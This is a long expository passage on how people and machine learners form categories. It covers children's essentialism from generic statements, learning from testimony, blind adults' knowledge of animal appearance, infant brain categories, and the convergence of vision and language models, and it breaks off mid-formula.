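According to Wodak and colleagues, people in different cultures essentialise much the same animal kinds but very different groups of people. Children must therefore learn from the people around them which groups to essentialise, though adults may never say outright that a group has an inner nature.

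Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek tested in 2012 whether children and adults pick up the belief from generics. They showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of Zarpies, an invented group of people that participants could not match to any group they already knew. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees", while others heard statements about individuals, such as "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees".

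According to Vasilyeva and colleagues, the researchers then measured essentialism by asking participants to explain what a Zarpie did, say whether Zarpies inherit their traits, and judge whether other Zarpies would share a trait. The usual test of inheritance is a story about a baby born to a Zarpie but raised by a mother from another group. A participant who expects the child to behave like a Zarpie thinks the trait comes from birth, not upbringing.

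Both the children and the adults essentialised Zarpies more after hearing generics. In a further study, the researchers led parents to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies, then had them talk about Zarpies with their children. These parents used more generics than parents who had not acquired the beliefs. Parents who essentialise a group may therefore pass on the belief through their choice of wording, without intending to or stating it. However, the researchers tested the two steps with different participants, so they did not observe a belief passing all the way from a parent to a child.

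Generics can also affect which people a child groups together. In *The role of generic language in the early development of social categorization*, Rhodes, Leslie and colleagues showed two-year-olds six people, one after another, all in clothes of the same colour. The children then saw pairs of new people, one in that colour and one in another, and had to point to another member of the group. The experiment varied only what the children heard about the first six people.

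| What the toddlers heard | Children | Chose the matching colour |
|---|---:|---:|
| "This is a Zarpie! Zarpies whisper when they talk" | 32 | 74% |
| "This is a Zarpie! This Zarpie whispers when she talks" | 32 | 50% |
| "Look at this one! This one whispers when she talks" | 33 | 41% |
| "This is a Zarpie", with nothing more | 17 | 55% |
| "These Zarpies whisper when they talk", about two people at a time | 15 | 56% |

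Only the toddlers who heard generics chose the matching colour more often than chance. Toddlers who heard only the name did no better than guessing, so those who heard about individuals were not simply being distracted from a category they would have learned anyway. Toddlers who heard plural sentences about particular Zarpies also did no better than guessing, so the generics did not succeed just because they were plural.

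The type of grouping may explain why these toddlers needed more than a name, although infants in other experiments divided up cartoon animals by name alone. The colour of someone's shirt is a poor guide to anything else about them, so a two-year-old has good reason to ignore it. A name may be enough to draw attention to a likely grouping, but children may need a sentence that presents an arbitrary one as a kind. They may soon outgrow this need, since among the toddlers who heard about "this Zarpie", the older ones chose the matching colour more often than the younger ones did.

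### Essence, kind or circumstance

Wodak and colleagues hold that listeners by default take a generic to be true because of something in the nature of the group. Other researchers think a generic conveys only that the property is no accident, and that listeners infer the reason from their other knowledge. Vasilyeva and colleagues give the example "women have trouble getting tenure-track positions in mathematics". A person who thinks women have less talent for mathematics might say this, but so might a campaigner against biased hiring. Vasilyeva and colleagues call the campaigner's explanation structural, meaning that it puts the cause in lasting circumstances outside the members of the group.

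Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented group, using generics about either biological or cultural properties. The children always took the properties to be more than accidental, but the four- and five-year-olds thought group members had acquired them through upbringing. Older children attributed them to upbringing or an inner essence, depending on the kind of property. If generics led directly to a belief in essences, the youngest children should have formed that belief too.

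Vasilyeva and colleagues tested structural explanations with 223 children aged three to eight. The children learned about Zarpies, who talk loudly, look up as they walk and sleep in trees, and about Lollies, who talk quietly, look down and sleep in caves. Some children also learned that Zarpies live among giants and must watch out for them, while Lollies live among elves and must avoid stepping on them. All the children then had to explain a new behavior, such as why Zarpies paint sparkling stripes on their hair.

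Children who knew about the giants and elves were less likely to give an inner cause, such as that Zarpies like stripes. Compared with children who heard only the generics, their odds of giving such an answer were about three quarters lower if they were under six and more than nine tenths lower if they were older. They were also less likely to expect a Zarpie baby raised by a Lollie to grow up like its birth mother. Because the researchers had more or less told these children about an outside cause, the result shows that generics are compatible with one, but not that children would think of it themselves.

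The same experiment raises a more serious difficulty for the essentialist view. Children who heard only about individuals, as in "This Lollie sleeps in a cave", gave inner causes as often as those who heard plain generics, and their answers about the adopted baby were no different. The effect of generics found in 2012 therefore did not appear on these two measures. One possible reason is that every child heard about two contrasting groups, each with its own name and land, which could suggest that they were different kinds of people even without generics.

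Someone who believed only that Zarpies are a kind would also score high on some of the questions that researchers use to measure essentialism. Stephenson, Moran and colleagues, in *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs*, asked why a Zarpie doesn't like walking in mud. "Because a lot of Zarpies are afraid of mud" counted as essentialist, and "he doesn't want to get his shoes dirty" did not. Yet Zarpies might all be afraid of mud because their parents taught them to be. The question of how many other Zarpies buzz when they are angry has the same problem. The story of the adopted baby is better evidence about hidden natures because it separates birth from upbringing. It is one of the measures on which Vasilyeva and colleagues found no effect of generics.

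Stephenson and colleagues focus on who is speaking. They start from the proposal that a listener takes a generic as a sign of how the speaker sees the group, and adopts that view. This would explain a result they cite, in which generics increased essentialism even when their content was explicitly anti-essentialist. It also predicts that a generic will have less effect when the speaker doesn't know the group.

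In two experiments with 448 children aged five to nine and 433 adults, a narrator who had either lived in a town for a long time or never been there before introduced some Zarpies there. When she was a long-time resident, adults in the first experiment had 2.2 times the odds of giving an essentialist answer if she used generics instead of talking about individuals. When she was a newcomer, generics made no reliable difference. For the children, generics multiplied the odds by only 1.2, and the effect did not depend on whether the narrator was a resident or a newcomer, although nearly all of them had understood what she knew.

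The children had heard all eight statements before answering any questions, so they might have remembered the generics and forgotten who said them. In the second experiment, each question came straight after a statement. This time, generics from the knowledgeable speaker roughly tripled the odds of an essentialist answer in both children and adults, and generics from the newcomer had no reliable effect in either group. This version left out the adopted baby, so it is weaker evidence about essences than about Zarpies being a kind. Among the children, the difference between the speakers became reliable only at around age seven, though Stephenson and colleagues advise caution about that figure. A younger child, or an older one who has forgotten where a statement came from, may adopt a view of a group from someone who was only guessing.

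## Learning categories from what others say

A child can check for herself that tigers are striped, but not that germs made her ill, that her great-grandparents came from another country, or that dinosaurs died out before there were people. Nearly everything she knows about such things comes from other people's testimony, and so do the categories "germ", "ancestor" and "dinosaur".

In a 2006 review, the psychologists Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig collected cases in which children learn from adults about things they can't easily observe for themselves. Children learn this way that the Earth is round, that thinking depends on the brain, and that life depends on organs inside the body. They also learn about God's powers and the afterlife, which the adults haven't observed either, so testimony can do more than pass on adults' observations. Children think about the invisible things of religion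 and science in much the same way.

Some children are nevertheless surer of germs than of God. Harris and Koenig suspect that the difference comes from how people talk. A parent who says "Wash your hands, they're covered in germs" takes it for granted that germs exist, while one who says "I believe in God" lets the child know that some people don't. Harris told the Harvard Gazette (2004) that children have "quite good antennae for the degree of consensus" on a topic.

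Another possible explanation is that children have some direct experience of germs when they fall ill. Shaocong Ma, Harris and colleagues reject it in *Scientific and religious beliefs are primarily shaped by testimony* (2024) because even experiences that seem direct often depend on testimony. A child feels her fever herself, but somebody has to tell her that a germ caused it. If they are right, she gets a causal variable from other people. The category "infection" includes her fever and a red, swollen cut but not sunburn, although the cut looks more like sunburn than like a fever.

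### When a name contradicts appearance

Children see nothing that contradicts what adults tell them about germs. Vikram Jaswal studied how children respond when an adult's statement seems plainly wrong. He showed children things that looked like members of one familiar category, called each one by the name of another, and had the children make a judgment that depended on the category. For example, children saw an animal that looked like a cat, heard it called a "dog", and had to decide whether it drinks milk or chews bones.

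Jaswal and Markman's 2007 experiments showed that 24-month-olds are surprisingly willing to go along with an adult who calls a cat-like animal a dog. At this age, the children most likely to accept a surprising name are those with larger vocabularies, who are also better at recognising unusual members of a category. So toddlers don't seem to accept the name because they are unsure what a cat looks like.

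Preschoolers are more guarded. In Jaswal's 2004 experiments, three- and four-year-olds often went by appearance when the adult simply used a name that didn't match how the thing looked, which they could take for a slip of the tongue. They accepted the name more readily when the adult showed that it was intentional, by saying that they wouldn't believe it but this was actually a dog. Lane and Harris (2015) note that preschoolers often reject claims about an object's colour or identity that contradict what they have just seen. A father who says that a whale isn't a fish is more likely to be believed, because he shows that he knows it looks like one.

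Children also take account of who is speaking. In the standard experiment, which Koenig, Clément and Harris published in 2004, two adults name familiar objects, and one gets the names wrong, calling a ball a shoe, for instance. Each adult then gives a different name to an object the child has never seen. Three- and four-year-olds who can say which adult was wrong tend to adopt the accurate adult's name for the new object. In 2007 Pasquini and colleagues found that four-year-olds preferred the more accurate adult even when both made mistakes, while three-year-olds did so only if one adult had made none.

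A child can use a speaker's past accuracy to judge claims she can't check, since an adult who is right about balls and shoes is probably a better guide to germs than one who is wrong about them. But Lane and Harris point out that children usually hear from one person at a time, and can only accept or reject what that person says. A child who picks the more accurate of two speakers might still believe the less accurate one if she heard only that speaker.

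### Words that depend on experts

Adults, too, use many words without knowing enough to apply them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought of each as a common deciduous tree. The two words still meant different things when he said them, so a word's meaning can't be just whatever its speaker has in mind. If he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong, and he would have accepted a botanist's correction.

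Putnam called his explanation the division of linguistic labour. Some people can tell elms from beeches, and the rest of us can talk about elms because we rely on those people. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, compare a word to an index into a table that a whole community maintains. In these terms, Putnam had the index for elms but knew little of what the table stores under it.

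In 1979 Tyler Burge argued that the community affects what people think as well as what their words refer to. He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it. The man tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it can't be in the thigh. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

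Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body, history and sensations, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There, the man says the same sentence and is right. Burge concluded that the man has a different belief in each case, since one is false and the other true, even though nothing inside him differs.

One objection is that the man has his own concept, which covers pains in joints and limbs, and is wrong only about which word other people use for it. Burge replied that the man doesn't act that way, because he thinks the doctor has corrected his belief about his illness rather than his use of a word.

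Even if Burge is right about what the man believes, the man's own grouping still guides his expectations. Until the doctor corrects him, he will expect a drug for arthritis to help his thigh. Similarly, someone who can't recognise an elm can learn that a fungus is killing elms, pass this on, and ask a gardener whether the tree by her gate is an elm, but she can't identify the tree herself. Deference can therefore make a person's word, and arguably a language model's, refer to the right things without giving either of them the experts' knowledge.

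The philosopher Diego Marconi divides knowledge of a word into two abilities, connecting it with other words and applying it to things. According to *Avoiding Conflict*, some brain disorders damage one ability and leave the other intact. A person can also be good at connecting a word with other words despite having had little chance to learn to apply it.

### What people born blind know about animals

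People blind from birth come closest to learning from words alone, though they can also touch, hear and smell things. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects they could handle, but less often for animals and for objects they could not handle. Most blind people can stroke a cat, but few have touched a hippopotamus, and none can learn its colour except from what others say.

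The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that blind people could learn little about colour from words. He supposed that a blind person who hears that marigolds are yellow might repeat it while thinking that "yellow" is a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested how much blind people know about what animals look like. They compared 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and a second sighted group, tested online, served as a reference.

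Participants ordered animals by size and height, picked which of three animals differed most in shape, and said whether each animal on a list had skin, scales, feathers or fur. They also sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's figures with the sighted group's.

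| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correlation between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Consistency of sighted people's words for their piles | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Blind group's match with evolutionary relatedness | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Sighted group's match with evolutionary relatedness | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The groups agreed closely on shape and texture but not on colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, but the blind group did not. On average, the two groups ranked the animals by size in nearly the same order, and 15 of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. Individual blind people were less exact, though. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently ranked bears above cows.

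Kim and colleagues found that the blind and sighted groups disagreed most about colour, although colour was by far the easiest to describe. They measured ease of description by how consistently sighted people worded their descriptions of the piles, using the same kind of score that Zettersten and Lupyan used for colour names. If blind people knew what animals look like by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour.

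Kim and colleagues therefore think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird, and that birds have feathers and wings, can work out roughly what an ostrich looks like without hearing one described. This works for shape and texture, which follow kind fairly well, but fails for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

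Blind participants' mistakes are better evidence for this than the correlations. Thirty percent of them answered that elephants have fur, and 50 percent that hippos do. They are unlikely to have heard this, but it is a reasonable guess about a mammal. More than half answered that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while most sighted people chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so reasoning from the category gave a more accurate answer than looking. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people picked the parrot, while most blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

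Blind people also seem to lose distinctions within a category before they lose the category. When sorting animals by shape, they tended to put all the land mammals together, while sighted people separated gorillas and bears from deer and lions. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues found something similar in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, where people rated how alike pairs of words are in meaning. Blind and sighted people agreed least about birds, which the blind participants rated as more alike than the sighted participants did. Even so, the blind participants' brains showed a specialised response to living things, as sighted people's do.

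### Inference or word counts

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, objected that blind people might learn what animals look like from which words occur together. They took embeddings from programs that learn to predict the words surrounding a given word, and measured how close animal names such as "shark" were to words such as "scales" and "feathers", and to one another. Although the programs had no built-in procedure for reasoning about kinds, their embeddings correlated with people's sortings of the animals by shape, texture and colour, and could be used to match animals to skin, scales, feathers or fur well above chance. The embeddings also partly matched the evolutionary relations between the animals, so blind people could have learned the kinds from text as well.

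In *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019), Kim and colleagues agree that language is probably a key source of this knowledge and that blind people may learn the kinds from it, but they disagree with Lewis et al. about the mechanism. Blind and sighted people resembled each other more than the embeddings resembled either group, and the embeddings produced errors that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Kim and colleagues doubt that anyone learns that lions have fur by tracking how often "lion" appears in the same contexts as "fur".

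This disagreement is narrower than it looks. Both sides accept that people's words carry information about which animals belong together, and that a learner can use that information to work out much of what the animals look like. A program that gives lions and bears similar embeddings can apply some of what it has learned about lions to bears, and Kim and colleagues allow that a model might make such inferences implicitly.

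Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, attacked the argument from colour instead. People don't necessarily mention a colour just because it is easy to describe. In 750 million words of film and television subtitles, the colour mentioned most often with an animal was wrong for 23 of the 30 studied. For example, white was mentioned with elephants more often than grey. A blind person who relied on descriptions would do badly on colour, just as the blind participants did.

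Kim and colleagues answered in *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019) that blind people don't follow these subtitle counts. When blind participants named the colours of their piles, they gave an animal's usual colour more often than an unusual one. A listener who hears "this crow is white" can work out that crows normally aren't, because otherwise nobody would have mentioned the colour. The subtitles also include names such as the Pink Panther and the Red Lion Hotel, which few people would take as evidence of what colour panthers and lions are.

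The subtitle counts weaken the original argument, which assumed that people describe what is easy to describe, but they don't explain why blind people attribute fur to hippos or choose the giraffe. Ostarek and colleagues also call the explanation from kinds circular, since people have to learn the kinds first, probably from speech. This is a fair objection to treating inference as an alternative to language. It also supports the idea that people inherit categories, because on this account blind people get the categories from other people's words and then use them to work out things that nobody told them. The experiment did not test where the kinds came from, though, and blind people may learn some of them from animals they can hear and touch.

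Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) later extended the same idea from animals to manufactured objects. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, they asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help only one serve its purpose.

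Blind and sighted people judged the same sort of object to be more colourful, and the difference between sorts of object was equally large in both groups. The blind group's estimates correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how useful it would be for each object to have many colours. When asked about a fairy tale book, one blind participant explained that colours catch a child's attention, while a sighted participant mentioned the books at home. A text-only version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave similar though not identical estimates, so text contains the information needed to make them.

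The blind participants could hardly have memorised how many colours a painkiller has. They used what they knew about what things are for, much of which they must have learned from other people. Some facts can't be worked out this way, so someone has to tell them. Hauptman and colleagues note that most blind people know that school buses are yellow, but that in earlier work only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow.

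### Different concepts behind the same word

Marconi assumed that people who know an everyday word such as "spoon" know it in much the same way, even if experts know more about elms. Marti, Wu and colleagues tested this assumption on animals and politicians in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They recruited 1,799 Americans online and gave each one a single target word. Someone given "finch" was asked whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and so on for all 36 pairs of the other nine animals. People answered every question twice, and gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases.

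The researchers then used a statistical procedure to divide people with the same target word into groups with similar answers. The procedure adds a group only if this fits the answers noticeably better. It also allows for how often people contradicted themselves, so careless answers alone should not produce extra groups. With about 100 people for each word, it found between 5 and 13 groups for an animal and between 9 and 19 for a politician.

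There can be many groups even when nearly everyone is in the same one, so Marti and colleagues estimated the chance that two randomly chosen people are in the same group. This is similar to the score for colour names, which gives the chance that two people use the same word. The chance was between 14 and 70 percent for the animals, depending on the word, and between 13 and 33 percent for the politicians. People were largely unaware of this disagreement. On most questions, they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

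These groups may not have different concepts. Asked whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, a person who thinks of ancestry will choose the chicken, and a person who thinks of swimming in cold seas may choose the whale, though both know the same facts about penguins. Someone who settled on one standard at the start would also answer consistently. In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues had 1,000 people say which adjectives apply to an animal or politician, and found between 6 and 11 groups for the animals. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were split over whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that people may also differ over what counts as graceful.

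Even if people differ only in which similarities they notice first, this can affect what they infer about one animal from another. Someone who groups penguins with whales may expect the two to share a disease that chickens don't have. This doesn't suggest that people would disagree about which birds to call penguins. A reader or a model will learn a fairly consistent use of the word from their writing, along with several different ideas of what a penguin resembles.

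## Categories formed without language

If a learner can form the category "bird" without language, a text-trained model's agreement with people about birds is weak evidence that the model inherited the category from them. Infants and networks trained only on pictures help to show which categories can be formed without language. Agreement on categories that these learners don't form would be stronger evidence of inheritance.

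### Infants at two months

In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues looked for categories in the brains of infants too young to know the words for them. They scanned 130 awake two-month-olds, and 65 infants at nine months. According to Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026), the two-month-olds lay on a beanbag in sound-cancelling headphones. They saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, rubber ducks and shopping carts.

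The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, so each picture produces a pattern of higher and lower activity. The researchers correlated the patterns from different infants. If a brain region groups things by category, pictures of two different cats should produce more similar patterns than pictures of a cat and a tree. The ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects, already showed this effect at two months. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the things in the pictures.

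The table shows how strongly the similarities between pictures in this region correlated with those in adults and with two broad divisions that organise adult vision.

| Age | Usable scans | Match with adults | Animate or inanimate | Large or small objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 months | 101 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 9 months | 44 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Adults | 17 | – | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The signal from the two-month-olds was faint. The average correlations between their patterns in this region all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, and the structure appeared only across thousands of comparisons between scans. The result therefore describes two-month-olds as a group, and any one baby might differ. In adults, a region at the side of the brain responds to objects, but O'Doherty and colleagues found no categories there at two or nine months.

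According to Nature Asia's *Infants can visually categorize objects at two months* (2026), which describes the same finding, the researchers could predict from brain activity which category an infant was looking at. Such prediction, called decoding, shows that the activity contains information that distinguishes cats from trees. This alone doesn't show that infants group objects, because the pixels of a photograph also contain that information and a photograph doesn't group anything. The infant result is stronger evidence of grouping because different cats, seen from different angles, produced similar patterns of brain activity. However, nobody tested whether infants who learn something about one cat expect it to be true of other cats.

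O'Doherty has described the finding in stronger and weaker terms. In the university's announcement, she said that infants' minds were "figuring out to which category they belonged". In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, she said that infants can distinguish a cat, then asked, "do they know what that is, what it means?"

The choice of pictures also favoured adult categories. The researchers picked things whose names children learn early, and kept only the pictures that produced the strongest and most separable responses in adult brains. The study shows that infants' brain activity matches these 12 groupings to some extent, but groupings that adults would not think to test might fit it just as well.

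It is also unclear where the infants' groupings come from. Two-month-olds see poorly and have seen little, so O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience alone explains the groupings and suggest that evolution may have prepared the brain to separate categories. But they also found that neural networks trained on photographs, with or without labels, matched the infants' brain activity better than an untrained network did. The features that matched can therefore be learned from pictures alone.

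### Networks that learn from unlabelled pictures

A network can learn from pictures without being told what is in them. In *contrastive learning*, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph, perhaps by cropping it differently and changing the colours. Training adjusts the network so that the two copies get similar embeddings and copies of different photographs get dissimilar ones. If s is the similarity between two copies of one photograph, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities between a copy and other photographs, the error is:

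error = −log [ exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …) ]

With a single other photograph, the error is 0.69 if the network gives it the same similarity score as the matching copy. If the matching copy scores 0.9 and the other photograph 0.1, the error falls to 0.37. The formula doesn't refer to dogs or cars, and it pushes photographs of different dogs apart, so any grouping of dogs has to come from what their pictures have in common.

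Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, compared the groupings in a self-supervised network with named categories. They used 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories, which belong to 20 broader ones such as "large carnivores" (bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves). They trained the network on some of the categories and tested it on others. They averaged the embeddings of ten pictures from each new category, then assigned each remaining picture to the category with the nearest average.

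The network's errors show which categories it represents as similar, such as wolves and bears if it often confuses wolves with bears but seldom with chairs. Kataoka and colleagues clustered the categories by these errors and found that the clusters resembled the broader named categories. The errors also resembled those of people who had sorted photographs quickly. The experimenters supplied the names and the ten examples only after training, so the network had learned to separate these categories without either.

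However, the photographs themselves reflect human interests. Someone chose to photograph a dog and put it in the middle of the frame, so two crops of that picture will usually both show some of the dog. A network that learns to match the crops therefore learns to treat the parts of a dog as belonging together. People also chose which pictures to collect. ImageNet, the best-known collection, consists of photographs filed under named classes, so a network trained on it without the names still learns from pictures that people selected class by class.

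Recordings from a child's point of view avoid some of this selection. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained on about 200 hours of video of one child's life between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network had learned by matching 600,285 frames with 37,500 things adults said to the child at the time. They asked whether it had also formed categories for things nobody had named, such as rugs.

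They looked for single units in the network that responded to one kind of object. To test the "rug" unit, they showed the network four pictures, one of them a rug, and checked which picture activated the unit most. The correct picture produced the strongest activation 76.8 percent of the time for objects outside the network's vocabulary and 79.5 percent of the time for objects that the adults had named. Guessing would give 25 percent.

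Another network, trained on the same child's video without any speech, scored 78.0 percent on objects outside the vocabulary, such as rugs. Including adults' speech in the training therefore made no visible difference to whether a network could pick out these objects.

This test is lenient. Ke and colleagues found matching units for slightly less than half of the 200 kinds of object, but a network with random settings also had them for about 28 percent, so some of the matches must be accidental. They found the units using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, so language guided the search for the network's categories even though it played no part in forming them. A child's home is also full of things that people designed for distinct purposes, so even this video shows a world already arranged by human categories.

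### Whether vision and language models converge

Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text might each match human categories in different ways, so comparing the networks with each other is a more direct test. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow they converge on one representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. The related natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of learner will settle on the same categories.

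Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested for a shared structure by trying to turn one set of embeddings into the other. They gave each visual concept the average embedding of its pictures, and each word the average of its embeddings in Wikipedia sentences. Using some known pairs, such as pictures of apples and the word "apple", they then found the rotation R that brought the picture embeddings A closest to the word embeddings B:

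minimise ‖AR − B‖, where RᵀR = I

The condition on the right ensures that R leaves all distances and angles among the pictures unchanged. So if R was fitted on other things and still places a picture of a lemon near the word "lemon", the pictures and the words must already have been arranged in a similar way.

With the best pair of models, 64 percent of new concepts landed among the 100 words nearest the correct one, out of 79,059 words. Chance would give 0.15 percent. Li and colleagues observe that a neighbourhood of 100 words corresponds roughly to a broad class of meanings. Only about one concept in twenty landed on exactly the right word, so the models matched better on broad classes than on specific concepts.

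The best vision model had learned from labelled pictures, which could have given it human categories directly. A model trained only to fill in hidden patches of photographs still reached about 55 percent. Li and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence for their view, because for vision models without labels and language models "the only common source of bias is the world". But this model's photographs came from ImageNet, where people had chosen them to illustrate named classes, so human categories are a second common source of bias.

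Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, examined how fine the agreement is. They used a measure from the original work on the Platonic hypothesis. Take a picture and its caption, find the k nearest pictures in the vision model and the k nearest captions in the language model, and count how many belong to the same pairs:

overlap = (number of shared neighbours) / k

In a collection of 1,024 pairs, with k set to 10, the overlap averaged 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million pairs, the average fell to 0.008. Two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept an overlap of at least 0.35 in the larger collections.

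A small collection may hold only a few cars, so both models pick those as neighbours of a car. In a large collection, the vision model can find a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Each model orders the items within a category consistently, but the two orders differ. When the researchers set the neighbourhood at one percent of the collection, agreement stayed steady as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories, which is "expected from overlapping internet data", but not a single representation.

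Vision and language models do partly agree on fine distinctions, though. On ImageNet pictures with long captions, Koepke and colleagues also compared all the similarities within each class, not just the nearest neighbours. By this measure, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 percent as high as agreement between vision models.

Poor captions account for some of the gap. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* makes the point that a language model's embedding of a caption reflects both the scene and the quirks of that particular wording.<br>

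Studies comparing vision and language models generally leave this noise uncorrected, according to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026). In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models peaked at 0.14 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions, but at more than 0.3 with careful descriptions. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. With good captions, language models that scored higher on general-knowledge tests also agreed more with vision models. These figures come from collections of 1,024 pairs, so they mostly concern broad categories.

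*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a proof that a network trained on pictures and a network trained on texts can converge. The two learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if the pictures and texts depict the same world and training pairs up examples in a way that reflects the same relations between states of that world. The paper also describes a small text network, trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images, that agreed with vision models better than language models hundreds of times its size did.

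The theorem's conditions matter here because people photograph and describe much the same things, so "the same world" may be only the part of the world that people care about. Agreement between the two kinds of model shows that a text-trained model could have the broad category "car" without depending on how people use the word, but it is poor evidence that a learner with other interests would also have the category.

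### Merging states that have the same effects

Researchers can also look for categories in raw measurements, where no photographer has framed anything. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, start from fine-grained states and merge those that have the same effects. Two states x₁ and x₂ of a possible cause belong together if, for every outcome y:

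P(y | someone sets the cause to x₁) = P(y | someone sets the cause to x₂)

Suppose that a coast has four kinds of day, with these made-up chances of damage:

| Day | Wind | Rain | Chance of a flood | Chance of fallen trees |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | strong | heavy | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | light | heavy | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| C | strong | little | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | light | little | 0.1 | 0.0 |

If the outcome is flooding, the method merges A with B and C with D. This forms the category "heavy rain" without using the word. Days in this category all have the same flood risk, unlike days in the forecaster's "storm" category, so its risk stays at 0.6 however common each kind of day is.

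If the outcome is fallen trees, A merges with C instead. If both kinds of damage matter, all four days stay separate. The method therefore doesn't need names for its categories, but someone still has to choose which effects count.

The definition concerns what happens when someone sets the cause, not what an observer sees. Low and high readings on a barometer go with different weather, so an observer would put them in different groups. Turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so as causes of weather the two readings belong in the same group. Chalupka and colleagues had proved earlier that the causal grouping is almost always the observational one with some of its groups merged. Observation can therefore supply candidate groups, and experiments can show which to merge.

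They applied the observational version to the Pacific Ocean. El Niño is a recurring warming of the eastern Pacific that accompanies weaker easterly winds and affects weather around the world. Their data were 13,140 pairs of maps from 1979 to 2014, one of winds near the equator and one of sea surface temperature, each averaged over a week. No map had a label indicating whether El Niño was under way.

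A neural network learned to predict temperature maps from wind maps. The researchers grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions, then grouped temperature maps by how likely they were to occur with each group of winds. They set the number of groups at four for each. In one temperature group, about 75 percent of the weeks met the usual definition of El Niño, water more than 0.5°C warmer than normal in a certain part of the Pacific. In another, about 85 percent met the definition of La Niña, the opposite condition. El Niño appeared only when winds along the equator were unusually westerly, and it appeared a quarter of the time under those winds.

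Grouping the temperature maps by resemblance alone was much worse at picking out the two conditions, even with 16 groups. The full method was also much worse when the researchers shuffled the maps so that winds and temperatures no longer matched. El Niño's relation to the winds is therefore part of what sets it apart, as the method assumes.

This result is good evidence that a learner can reach a scientific category without being told about it, though people helped by choosing the stretch of ocean where El Niño happens, the two quantities to measure, and which of them to treat as the cause. Chalupka and colleagues also warn that the sea affects the winds in return, and that without experiments the learner's groups may not be causal.

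### When a language model proposes the variables

*Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from text instead. In its main example, a seller has customers' reviews of apples and wants to know what affects the ratings. A language model reads some of the reviews and proposes factors, such as sweetness, with instructions for scoring them. For sweetness, a review scores 1 if the customer liked it, −1 if it disappointed them, and 0 if they didn't mention it. A language model then scores every review, turning the text into a table of numbers.

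From here on, statistics decide. A proposed factor W stays only if it tells us something about the rating Y that the factors already kept, M, do not. In terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty written H, this means:

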